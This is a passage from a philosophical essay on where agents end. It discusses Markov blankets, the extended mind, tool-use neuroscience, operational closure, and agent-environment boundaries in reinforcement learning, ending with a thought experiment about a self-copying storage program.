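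Hohwy gives three reasons for excluding the notebook. First, it doesn't seem to exchange predictions and errors with the brain as levels of the brain do with one another. Second, it would have to belong to a system that keeps its prediction errors low over the long run. A gun may help its owner survive an encounter with a tiger, but the system that persists is most likely the ordinary organism. Third, the notebook would be both part of Otto's mind and something that his mind represents, which would give us two overlapping agents centred on one body. Hohwy thinks it is simpler to say that Otto has learned to expect reliable information from his notebook. Hohwy admits that none of these reasons is conclusive.

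Clark replied in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017). Against the first reason, he argues that a part of a predictive system need not make predictions itself. Some birds swallow stones that grind their food, and the stones help keep the birds alive without doing anything complicated. Against the third, he argues that overlapping boundaries are common, as with a cell inside a liver. A blind person's cane helps supply the evidence while it is in use, but becomes an object to search for when its owner loses it.

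Clark replies to the second reason with the example of a caterpillar, which crawls and eats leaves but becomes a butterfly that flies and drinks nectar. The caterpillar's way of life and its boundary with the world both end, but the animal survives. Clark concludes that no single blanket characterises the insect throughout its life, and that we should identify it with a continuing process that builds a succession of blankets. He thinks that people are "mentally metamorphic" in the same way, because they learn to use pens, notebooks and phones, and later stop using them.

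Metamorphosis is a strong argument against tying an agent to one fixed blanket, but weaker support for counting a phone as part of its owner. A caterpillar makes the butterfly out of its own body, whereas a person who buys a phone does not make it. Clark expects Hohwy to object that genes determine metamorphosis while a phone comes along by chance, and he answers that learning is also part of our biological inheritance. This is true, but learning to use something changes the learner whether or not the thing becomes part of the learner, as when a sailor learns to use the wind.

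Fabry makes a different objection to Hohwy in *Transcending the evidentiary boundary*. She argues that his sharp boundary comes from an analogy, and that the predictive theory itself doesn't require us to give up the idea that thinking involves the body and its surroundings.

### Whether blankets can decide

In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* (2021), Kirchhoff and Kiverstein use Markov blankets to argue that the mind's boundary is "negotiable" and can move outwards to include things beyond the body. They think this approach avoids the old dispute about where the mind ends, because someone can look for a blanket without first assuming that thinking stops at the skull or needs nonderived content.

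In *Extended predictive minds*, Facchin accepts for the sake of argument that blankets are real boundaries of living systems, but denies that they can establish where the mind ends. If a blanket is the boundary of an organism, using it as the boundary of the mind assumes that the mind stops where the organism does. If an organism has many nested blankets, we need some other criterion to choose the mind's blanket, and that criterion determines where the mind ends. Clark and others choose the blanket according to what they want to explain. Facchin objects that a researcher who wants to explain only the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, doesn't thereby show that the mind is the hippocampus.

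A simple chain of influences shows the difficulty:

museum's location → friend's remark → notebook entry → sight of the page → Otto's decision → Otto's steps

If the inside is just the decision, the sight of the page and the steps form a blanket, and the notebook is outside. If the inside is the entry, the sight of the page and the decision, the friend's remark and the steps form a blanket, and the notebook is inside. Both blankets perfectly screen off the inside from the outside. As with the fox, the blanket depends on which inside we choose, so we can't determine from the statistics which one surrounds Otto's mind.

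Facchin adds that a blanket may consist of things that make no sense as the boundary of a mind. Unemployment and divorce, for example, are correlated with depression, so they might appear as blanket variables in a model of a patient. *There is no “inference within a model”*, a short commentary on the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues, raises a further problem. If "internal" just means "inside the blanket", everything that makes up a mind is internal by definition, even the notebook. Hohwy would then be right, but only because "internal" had lost the meaning that made his claim interesting.

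These objections are convincing on the question of whether a tool is part of the agent. Markov blankets are still useful for the smaller task of describing how information reaches whatever we have already decided to call the agent.

### Tools in the brain

Neuroscientists have studied this question by looking at how the brain responds to tools. Iriki and colleagues, in *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996), trained monkeys to pull in food with a rake. They recorded neurons in the parietal cortex that responded both to touch on the hand or arm and to objects the monkey saw nearby, and mapped the region where a visible object triggered each neuron. After a few minutes of raking, the region for some neurons stretched along the whole rake. For others, it grew to cover the space the monkey could now reach. Simply holding the rake did not have this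 effect.

Many researchers took this as evidence that using a tool extends the brain's representation of the space around the body. Holmes reviewed that claim in *Does tool use extend peripersonal space?* (2012) and re-analysed seven experiments on people, one of them unpublished. Participants felt a vibration on a finger or thumb and reported whether it came from the upper or lower position, while trying to ignore a light. A light that doesn't match the vibration's position slows people down most when it is close to the hand. If a tool extends the space around the hand, lights near the far end of the tool should start to slow people down in the same way.

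Holmes found that tool use did not literally extend this space, but the effects were small and the experiments had little statistical power, so he also questioned whether the task could test the idea. A light at the end of a tool might slow people down because they are attending to that spot, regardless of what their brains treat as near the hand. Attention might also explain the monkey results, since a neuron might respond to food near the rake because the monkey is about to reach for it.

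Miller and colleagues, in *Sensing with tools extends somatosensory processing beyond the body* (2018), studied touch instead of vision by asking people to judge where an object had tapped a wooden rod in their hand. People did this accurately, much as they can on their own skin. A tap makes the rod vibrate in several patterns at once, and each pattern has points where the rod stays still. A tap at one of these points doesn't set off that pattern, so the mixture of vibrations depends on where the tap landed. The team measured these vibrations and used a computer model of the nerves in the hand to show that the timing of nerve signals could preserve the location of the tap. The signals in the model also predicted people's judgements.

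We learn more about the rod from this result than we learn about the rake from the monkey experiment. The rod turns the position of a tap into a pattern of vibration before any nerve responds, and skin and the tissue beneath it do the same to some extent. By the parity principle, we might therefore count the rod as part of the person's sense of touch while she is using it.

But these experiments measure what the brain represents, which can't establish whether a tool is part of the agent. Many people still feel a limb after it has been amputated, so the brain can represent a body part that no longer exists. People also feel almost nothing of their livers, which are certainly parts of them. The monkey's neurons responded to food too, which nobody considers part of the monkey before it is eaten. A change in representation is good evidence that an animal has learned to act or sense through a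 tool, which means that its interface has moved, but the edge of the agent may have stayed where it was.

### The air bubble and the web

Some external structures have a stronger claim than a rake to being part of the agent that uses them. The physiologist J. Scott Turner argued in *The Extended Organism* (2000) that structures animals build outside their bodies can work as organs. Di Paolo suggested in *Extended Life* (2009) that structures like a diving insect's air bubble are so closely tied to the insect's vital functions that we might call the living system itself extended.

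The bubble keeps the insect alive under water, and the insect maintains the bubble with its hairs and its trips to the surface. Oxygen from the water helps refill the bubble, but as the insect breathes, nitrogen makes up a larger share of the gas and slowly leaks out. The bubble shrinks, and in many species the insect has to return to the surface for fresh air.

This satisfies the operational version that requires parts to sustain one another. It arguably satisfies closure of constraints too, if we treat the surface between air and water as the constraint. That surface channels oxygen towards the insect and lasts much longer than any one molecule takes to cross it. The insect's hairs hold the surface in place, and the insect grew them with the help of earlier breathing.

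As with the coat, whether the bubble is a path blanket depends on how we describe it. If we record only its average oxygen level, the bubble is a collider like the one-layer coat, because both the insect and the water affect that level. Adding the insect's air tubes as an inner layer could restore the screening for oxygen, because the tubes exchange gas with the bubble and the tissues but not directly with the water.

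Di Paolo argued that an organism and the same organism as a thinker need not have the same extent, and that cognition has no location because it is a relation between an agent and its world. He did not conclude that the insect's mind extends into the bubble. Clark similarly says that we should not assume that metabolic and cognitive boundaries coincide. If they are right, the notebook raises the question of what takes part in Otto's thinking, and the bubble raises the separate question of what makes up the living insect.

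Clark nevertheless uses the spider's web to support his case for the notebook. He counts the web as a proper part of the system that persists because it contributes to the spider's survival, even though it is outside the spider's body. He treats the notebook the same way, since an address in it might help its owner get to work, earn money and eat.

The comparison overlooks an important difference between a web and a notebook. A spider makes its web from its own silk, repairs or replaces it, and gets the material for more silk from the prey it catches. Many orb-weaving spiders also eat their old webs and reuse the protein. A notebook's owner doesn't make the paper. The notebook may help its owner earn a living, but that test is too broad, because the bus to work would also pass it.

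### Does the boundary move at every consultation?

If a tool belongs to an agent only while the agent is using it, the agent's boundary must move whenever that use starts or stops. If Otto opens his notebook 30 times a day for ten seconds each time, his boundary would expand and shrink 30 times, and the notebook would belong to him for only five minutes a day. Clark and Chalmers avoid this by asking whether the notebook is reliably available, so it belongs to Otto all day.

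More recent authors are more willing to let the boundary move. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) suggests that people who hand over a task to an intelligent tool "pull in" their Markov blankets, because they no longer control certain actions or attend to certain signals. The paper also calls for models in which blankets grow and shrink as attention shifts. It proposes detecting these changes in records of how people use computers, but it is theoretical and contains no results.

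Carl, Mizowaki and colleagues (2025), in *From Representation to Enactment*, apply similar ideas to translators, who work with a source text, dictionaries and translation software. They follow Kirchhoff and Kiverstein in describing the mind's boundary as temporary and negotiable. In their view, the translator and the tools affect each other so quickly and closely that we can't isolate where the brain's work stops and the tool's begins. They think this removes the need to decide what "extends", because the mind emerges along with the processes it includes.

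We can describe a consultation more simply by using the same candidate blanket for the whole day: the light reaching the translator's eyes, the sounds reaching her ears, her movements, and her body's other exchanges with the world. When she opens a dictionary, the light comes from a different object, but the list of blanket variables stays the same. The dictionary has become part of the route by which information reaches her. This description is enough for most purposes, and it doesn't require us to extend her boundary to include the dictionary.

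Attention doesn't have to move the blanket either. A translator who ignores a noise in the street may still work more slowly because of it, so leaving the noise out of the blanket would let some influence through. If the noise had no effect on her, leaving it out would do no harm, but that would only show which variables mattered at the time, not that she had lost a part.

Carl and colleagues' argument is stronger for tools that the user also changes. A printed dictionary stays the same after a translator reads it, but translation software often stores each sentence she finishes and suggests it when a similar one comes up. This makes the stored translations more like Otto's notebook than like a dictionary. But it doesn't show that the boundary between her and the software dissolves, because two things can affect each other continuously and remain distinct, as the beads on springs did.

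### A stick, a notebook and a web

We can apply both criteria to a stick that someone uses once to knock down an apple, a notebook that Otto relies on daily, and a spider's web. We'll suppose that Otto has a heart condition and uses the notebook to record when he has taken his tablets, so that it matters for his survival.

None of the three is a complete blanket by itself. The person with the stick can also see the tree, Otto can hear his neighbours, and the spider feels the wind on its body as well as through the web. With a detailed enough list of variables, we could draw one path blanket that includes each thing with its user and another that leaves it out. The blanket criterion therefore allows either boundary for both the stick and the web, although they relate to their users very differently.

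The operational versions do distinguish them:

| A thing belongs if it | Stick used once | Otto's record of his tablets | Spider's web |
|---|---|---|---|
| contributes to survival | Seldom | Yes | Yes |
| also depends on its user | No | The entries do, but not the paper | Yes |
| belongs to a closure of constraints | No | Yes, if Otto maintains it | Yes |

The stick might save a starving person's life, so it could briefly pass the loosest version of the test. It fails the other two versions because the person does nothing to keep the stick in existence.

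Otto's record is the most surprising case. It is a constraint on his behaviour because reading an entry changes what he does next but doesn't change the entry. The tablets keep his heart and brain working, which he uses to update the record and copy it into a new notebook when the old one is full. The record then survives even though all the paper has been replaced, much as a membrane survives the replacement of its molecules. If a nurse kept the record for him, it would be just as useful, but Otto's own writing would no longer be part of the loop. Clark and Chalmers could still count the nurse's record as part of his memory if he had accepted what it said and trusted it in the same way.

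The museum's address meets all of Clark and Chalmers' conditions, but Otto would live just as long without seeing the exhibition. We could still count the address as part of Otto by using the broader idea of a self-sustaining habit, as Kiverstein and colleagues do. Otto's habit of writing things down sustains itself because it gives him a useful notebook, which encourages him to keep writing. The address would then belong to Otto as a person with certain habits, but not as an organism that has to stay alive.

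The web passes every operational version, but the spider can go without one for a while and build another. Its old web can therefore be a part of it without being a part it needs to remain the same spider. Whether we count the web as missing during that time depends on the timescale. The closed organisation consists only of structures in the spider's body over an hour without a web, but it includes the web over several weeks of building, catching and rebuilding.

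## Is there one correct boundary, or does it depend on the observer?

The spider's web counted as part of the spider over several weeks but not over an hour, and Otto's notebook could be inside or outside a Markov blanket depending on which variables we called internal. Perhaps agents have no boundaries of their own, and we draw them to suit our questions. If so, two people who drew different boundaries around the same animal could both be right.

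### Blankets in the model and boundaries in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues think that researchers often mistake a Markov blanket, which is a feature of a model, for a feature of the system being modeled. A scientist chooses the model's variables and which influences to include, partly based on the available data and the model's purpose. Two good models of the same animal may therefore have different blankets. We need a reason beyond the mathematics to conclude that one of these blankets is the animal's boundary.

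"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" calls a blanket in a model a "Pearl blanket" and a supposed boundary in the world a "Friston blanket". Pearl blankets require no special assumptions, but they can't settle where agents end. Using Friston blankets to settle it means defending extra premises, and the answer depends mostly on those premises.

Their example of the knee-jerk reflex shows how much depends on the model. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a small hammer, neurons in the spinal cord respond, and the leg kicks. The patient can also move the leg on purpose, or somebody else can kick it:

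doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons ← brain's command ← patient's intention

spinal neurons → leg movement ← someone else's kick

Suppose the inside is the brain's command. By Pearl's rule, its blanket consists of the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the hammer, which is a co-parent because it also acts on the spinal neurons. If an agent consists of its inside and its blanket, the doctor's hammer is part of the patient. If we choose the spinal neurons as the inside instead, the blanket consists of the hammer, the brain's command, the leg movement and the other person's kick. The patient's intention and the doctor's intention are both outside.

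Bruineberg and colleagues consider the objection that this model is too simple. The hammer affects the neurons only by stretching a muscle, which sends a signal along a nerve. If we add the signal to the model, it replaces the hammer in the blanket of the brain's command, and the boundary moves from the doctor's hand to a nerve in the patient's leg.

Adding an influence can put the hammer back in the blanket. A patient who sees the hammer coming may tense the leg, which we can model with an arrow from the hammer to the brain's command. We could remove the hammer again by adding the light that reaches the patient's eyes as a step between the two. But there is always some cause even closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest junction between two nerve cells, so we can't find the edge by looking for the last cause before the inside.

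Scientists have reasons to prefer some models, such as simplicity, but the boundary they find then depends on their data. A brain scanner records the combined activity of many neurons, so a researcher who has only scans can't find a blanket around a single neuron. Bruineberg and colleagues also point out that a 2019 paper by Ramstead and others describes blankets as a result of a system's dynamics, but later refers to "placing" one around *Homo sapiens*. If researchers can place a blanket wherever they like, they can't use it to find out where the system ends.

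This argument is convincing up to a point. Once we have chosen the variables and what counts as inside, it is a question of fact whether the hammer's state gives any more information about the brain's command, and a scientist can get the answer wrong.

### Replies from the commentaries

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 35 commentaries on the paper. In *The Emperor Is Naked*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) grouped their replies to these under three questions: whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what people who use them have to believe about the world, and what the blankets can explain.

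Some defenders of realism reply that we should not expect a general theory of agents to yield a single boundary. A liver cell, a liver and a woman are all real, so a theory that found only one of them would be incomplete. We choose which one to study, but its boundary is real regardless, just as a mountain's height is real whether or not we choose to measure it. On this view, the extra assumptions needed to pick out a blanket are not arbitrary, because they specify which of several real patterns we are studying.

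This is a good answer to the complaint that there are many blankets. It is less helpful for finding agents, because things that nobody considers agents also have blankets, such as the empty disks in Pearson's simulation. We can accept that those blankets are real and still deny that they make a patch of chemicals an individual.

Another reply is that a blanket can represent a real boundary without being one. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff (2022), in *Scientific Realism about Friston blankets without Literalism*, accuse Bruineberg and colleagues of a "literalist fallacy", the assumption that a blanket can represent an organism's boundary only if the organism literally has a Markov blanket. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson, in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, connect this to the long dispute about how theories relate to what they represent. A 300-metre contour line on a map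 can be accurate or inaccurate about a hill even though there is no line on the hillside. Similarly, a blanket could be approximately right about a cell's edge even if the cell's inside and outside were never exactly independent.

In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) see a continuum between treating a blanket as a tool and treating it as real. A researcher can start with a convenient statistical model and gradually add causal detail, such as the processes through which a cell produces its own membrane. As the model improves, there is more reason to think its blanket represents something in the cell. Bruineberg and colleagues would call these additions extra assumptions, but Seth and colleagues regard them as part of the explanation, in which the blanket still describes the parts concerned with boundaries.

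It seems right that blankets can be approximately real, and scientists accept such approximations elsewhere. But in the cell example, we trust the blanket because we know how the cell makes its membrane. We identify the edge by this self-production and use the blanket to describe how influences cross it. Sánchez-Cañizares (2022) also defends the reality of blankets, but says that their reality depends on how physics distinguishes a system from its environment in the first place. That is close to admitting that blankets can't draw the distinction alone.

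A different suggestion is that the important blankets belong to the agent's own model of the world. To learn what its actions do, an animal has to treat them as coming from outside the events it is learning about. Otherwise it might press a lever, see a light come on, and expect food because the light usually comes before food. Rats can tell a light that signals food from a light they have caused themselves, so they must somehow separate what they do from what happens anyway. This division can differ between animals, because a light that one rat caused by pressing the lever is, for another rat, just something that happened.

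If an agent's boundary is where the agent itself places it, observers can be right or wrong about it, since a scientist can test where a rat places its own. The scientist has to keep the rat's model separate from the scientist's model of the rat, as Bruineberg and colleagues recommend. But an animal can be mistaken about its own boundary, as people with phantom limbs are, and a bacterium may have no model of itself at all. The suggestion explains how some agents distinguish their actions from other events, but it assumes that there is already an agent to distinguish them.

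### Choices behind the operational criterion

Applying the operational criterion also requires a model. An arrow in a diagram of processes is part of that model, not a dependence in the world, just as a Markov blanket in a graph is not a physical membrane. A researcher has to choose how finely to divide the processes, how long to observe them and which variables to treat as essential.

Whether we find operational closure can depend on how finely we divide a system into processes. If we treat everything a bacterium does as a single process, "living on sugar", there are no separate processes to sustain one another. If we treat every collision between molecules as a separate process, there is still no loop, because each collision happens only once and cannot be sustained by the others. We find a loop only at a level of detail in between, where a process such as "making membrane" can continue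 or stop.

Honeybees show why the other two choices matter. If we watch a worker bee for an afternoon and ask what keeps her alive, her muscles, gut and nerves depend on one another, and her blood sugar is an essential variable. If we watch the hive for several years, the original workers soon die, since a summer worker lives only about six weeks. The colony continues because workers raise new workers, and brood temperature, which they keep at around 35 °C, is an essential variable. Whether an act is good or bad can also depend on where we draw the boundary. A worker that stings a bear to defend the hive dies, which is bad for her but may be good for the colony.

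The best reply for the operational criterion is that a self-maintaining system settles these matters itself, because some changes end it and others don't. A woman dies within minutes without oxygen, within days without water and within weeks or months without food. An observer can choose whether to ask about an afternoon or a year, but that choice doesn't affect what would kill her in that time. Similarly, how long an enzyme lasts without replacement depends on the enzyme and its surroundings, so a biologist can discover the timescale at which replacement matters.

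The reply is incomplete, since anything will end if it changes in certain ways. Sawing a table in half ends the table, but only because people no longer have a use for the pieces. The cut doesn't spread, and nothing in the table closes it. A bacterium, by contrast, can sometimes seal a hole in its membrane and keep its other processes going. If it can't, materials leak out, the cell stops replacing its enzymes, and the damage spreads until all its processes stop.

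Suppose we made holes of different sizes in 1,000 bacteria and came back the next day. We would expect many intact cells and many remains, but very few cells in between. Someone who had never heard of bacteria could sort them into these two groups and work out how large a hole a cell can survive. That limit is a property of the bacteria, even though the experimenter chose to make holes.

This answers much of the worry about arbitrariness, but not all of it. When a worker bee dies, the colony is almost unchanged, so we still have to say whose survival we mean. That brings back part of the circularity objection. Some endings are also gradual. As a colony shrinks from 20,000 workers to 200, it gets worse at keeping its brood warm and the decline speeds up, but there may be no exact number at which it becomes unable to recover.

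Both criteria therefore depend on how we describe a system, but the Markov blanket criterion leaves us more to decide afterwards. Pearl's rule gives a blanket for any set of variables we choose as the inside, and with 20 variables there are over a million possible choices. For operational closure, once we have settled the timescale and which dependences are strong enough to count, we don't have to choose an inside to find the closed networks that can't be enlarged. These networks never overlap, so 20 processes can form at most ten networks of two or more processes.

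### Where a designer draws the line

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, the designer decides what counts as the agent and what counts as its environment. The agent is a learning program that receives information about the state of its environment, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. It searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that yields as much reward as possible over time.

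Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that learns to play a video game from the pictures on the screen. Designers often shrink the pictures first to make learning easier. We can say that the environment produces large pictures and the agent shrinks them, or that the environment produces small pictures. The program runs in exactly the same way under either description, yet Jiang finds that several of the quantities in the theory change:

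| Quantity | What it measures | Does it depend on the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | Expected future reward from each state, or from each action in each state | Yes |
| Optimal policy and its return | The best rule for acting, and what it earns | Yes |
| Bellman error | How far a value estimate is from the expected next reward plus the discounted estimate for what follows | Yes |
| Return of a fixed policy | What one given rule earns on average from the usual starting conditions | No |

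Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and only one possible action. The reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell A from B, so it estimates a reward of 0.5 in both. If we count the failure to distinguish them as part of the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, and the estimate is off by 0.5 each time. If we count it as part of the environment, there is a single situation with a random reward that averages 0.5, and the estimate is correct.

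The difference affects what a standard theorem can promise. With unlimited data, the theorem in this example guarantees a return of at least

best possible return − 2√(average squared error of the best available estimate)

The learner earns 0.5 on average with the boundary in either place, but the guarantee differs. With the boundary in the second place, the error is zero and the guarantee is 0.5. In the first place, the squared error is 0.25 and the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless because rewards are never negative.

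A coin game adapted from another of Jiang's examples shows how the best policy can change. Before a coin is tossed under a cup, the player may load it so that it lands heads 90% of the time. The player then bets on heads or tails without seeing the coin. If the state includes only what the player can see, the best policy is to load the coin and bet on heads, which wins 90% of the time. If the state also includes the coin's face, the best policy is to bet on whichever face is up, which always wins whether or not the coin is loaded. The fixed policy of leaving the coin alone and betting on heads wins half the time under either description.

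This matters if the player learns by copying an expert who can see the coin. The expert has no reason to load the coin, so the player sees someone bet on heads and tails about equally often, with no visible pattern. Jiang proves that demonstrations from a policy that is optimal for the wrong boundary can be completely useless to the learner.

Jiang derives a guarantee for a common learning method, and this guarantee stays the same wherever we draw the line between agent and environment. The usual theory requires the learner to have the right value available for every state, but Jiang requires only that the values be right on average over the kinds of data that the learner's own policies could produce. In the example with A and B, an estimate of 0.5 meets this requirement under both descriptions, and the guarantee is 0.5 for both. So we can accept several ways to draw the line and look for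 results that are the same for all of them.

A designer can also draw the boundary of an agent that is part of its environment. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning program that runs inside a larger computation, such as the Game of Life. The program has a formal boundary if, over some number of steps, the only outside cells that affect its internal state are its input cells. But when the rules are local, as they are in the Game of Life, only a limited set of outside cells can affect any finite set of cells over a given number of steps. For a single cell, these are its eight neighbours over one step and the 24 nearest cells over two. An empty patch of the grid therefore has a boundary in this sense too, so the definition describes the boundary of a program that someone has already picked out.

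### Working and broken thermostats

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the point from an agent's boundary to agency itself. They adapt Barandiaran and colleagues' definition into four conditions: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition first requires a choice that the system doesn't determine, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

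We could draw a thermostat's boundary around its sensor and switch, or include the heater it controls. Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which variables we put in a causal model, and whether it adapts depends on what we count as adapting. It turns the heat on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, which looks adaptive if any change in output counts. But it always follows the same rule, so it doesn't adapt if we require the rule to change.

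The goal is the most difficult condition. A working thermostat seems to have the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C. But Abel and colleagues point out that we can also say a broken thermostat, which gives the setting 20° whatever happens, has the goal of giving that setting. A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. Reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of this problem, because if every outcome has a reward of zero, any behaviour is consistent with pursuing that reward. We therefore need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, such as whether attributing a goal helps us predict the system.

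Abel and colleagues rely partly on Jiang for their claim about boundaries. The proposition they cite says that one can't always tell from ordinary data whether a learner has the right value function available, which is a separate point, but Jiang's list of quantities that depend on where the boundary is drawn does support them. They present their argument as philosophical and leave a precise definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work.

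The examples from Abel and colleagues show that we need to make choices before we can call something an agent. Abel and colleagues also claim that these choices are arbitrary, but the examples don't show this. We can test the two thermostats by opening a window in winter. The working one turns on the heat and the broken one does nothing different, so only the first behaves as if it had the goal of keeping the room warm. We can still say that the broken one has the goal of giving the setting 20°, but this adds nothing to saying that it always does so. So some frames are better than others for explaining what a system will do when conditions change.

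Physics also uses the word "frame". A passenger is at rest in the train's frame and moving in the station's. Speed is still not a matter of opinion, because physicists have exact rules for converting between frames and know which quantities stay the same in all of them. Jiang found a few such quantities for reinforcement learning, but nobody has yet worked out the rules for agency in general.

Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent's activity to help sustain the agent, which rules out thermostats however we describe their goals. Abel and colleagues expect any definition of agency to need a reference frame, and they are right that someone must still choose a level of detail and a timescale. But an observer has much less choice about what counts as success for a bacterium, which dies if its energy runs out, than for a thermostat, which a person can set to a different temperature.

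### Can a machine have essential variables of its own?

Many machines are less clear cases than the thermostat. Suppose a warehouse robot returns to its charger whenever its battery falls to 20%. An engineer chose that figure and could easily change it to 10%, but the motors stop at 0% whatever the engineer wants. Still, a robot with a flat battery stays intact and will carry on if someone recharges it a month later, so it needs charge to operate but not to continue existing.

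A learning program that gets a reward for keeping its charge above 20% is in the same position. It may become very good at finding the charger, but the designer could instead reward it for running the battery down, and it would learn to do that. The reward reflects what the designer wants the program to do, which may be unrelated to what keeps the program in existence.

As with the homeostat's 45° limit, we have to ask whether crossing a limit would end the machine and whether the machine acts to avoid crossing it. A thermostat would end if its circuits melted, but it doesn't act to avoid reaching that temperature. Nave (2022) distinguishes living systems from machines by the constant turnover of living systems' parts. This distinction mostly holds for the machines around us, but it doesn't follow that every possible machine has only the limits people assign to it.

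A storage program might keep three copies of itself and its files on separate disks, and make a new copy on a spare when a disk fails. If each disk independently has a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance of losing all three copies within 20 years is 26% without repairs, and about one in 50 million if the program replaces lost copies at the end of every day. An engineer chose to keep three copies and could have chosen two, but nobody chose the lower limit of zero, because with no copies left there is no program to make another.

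The number of copies is therefore the program's own essential variable, at least in a modest sense. The copies preserve the program and the program replaces lost copies, so each would eventually be lost without the other. The program gets its spare disks from outside, as a bacterium gets its sugar, but the bacterium turns sugar into new enzymes and membrane, while the program can only write on disks that people have built and will stop when they no longer supply them. The program's boundary would include the copies and the copying but not the disks, much as Otto's record of his tablets included the entries but not the paper.
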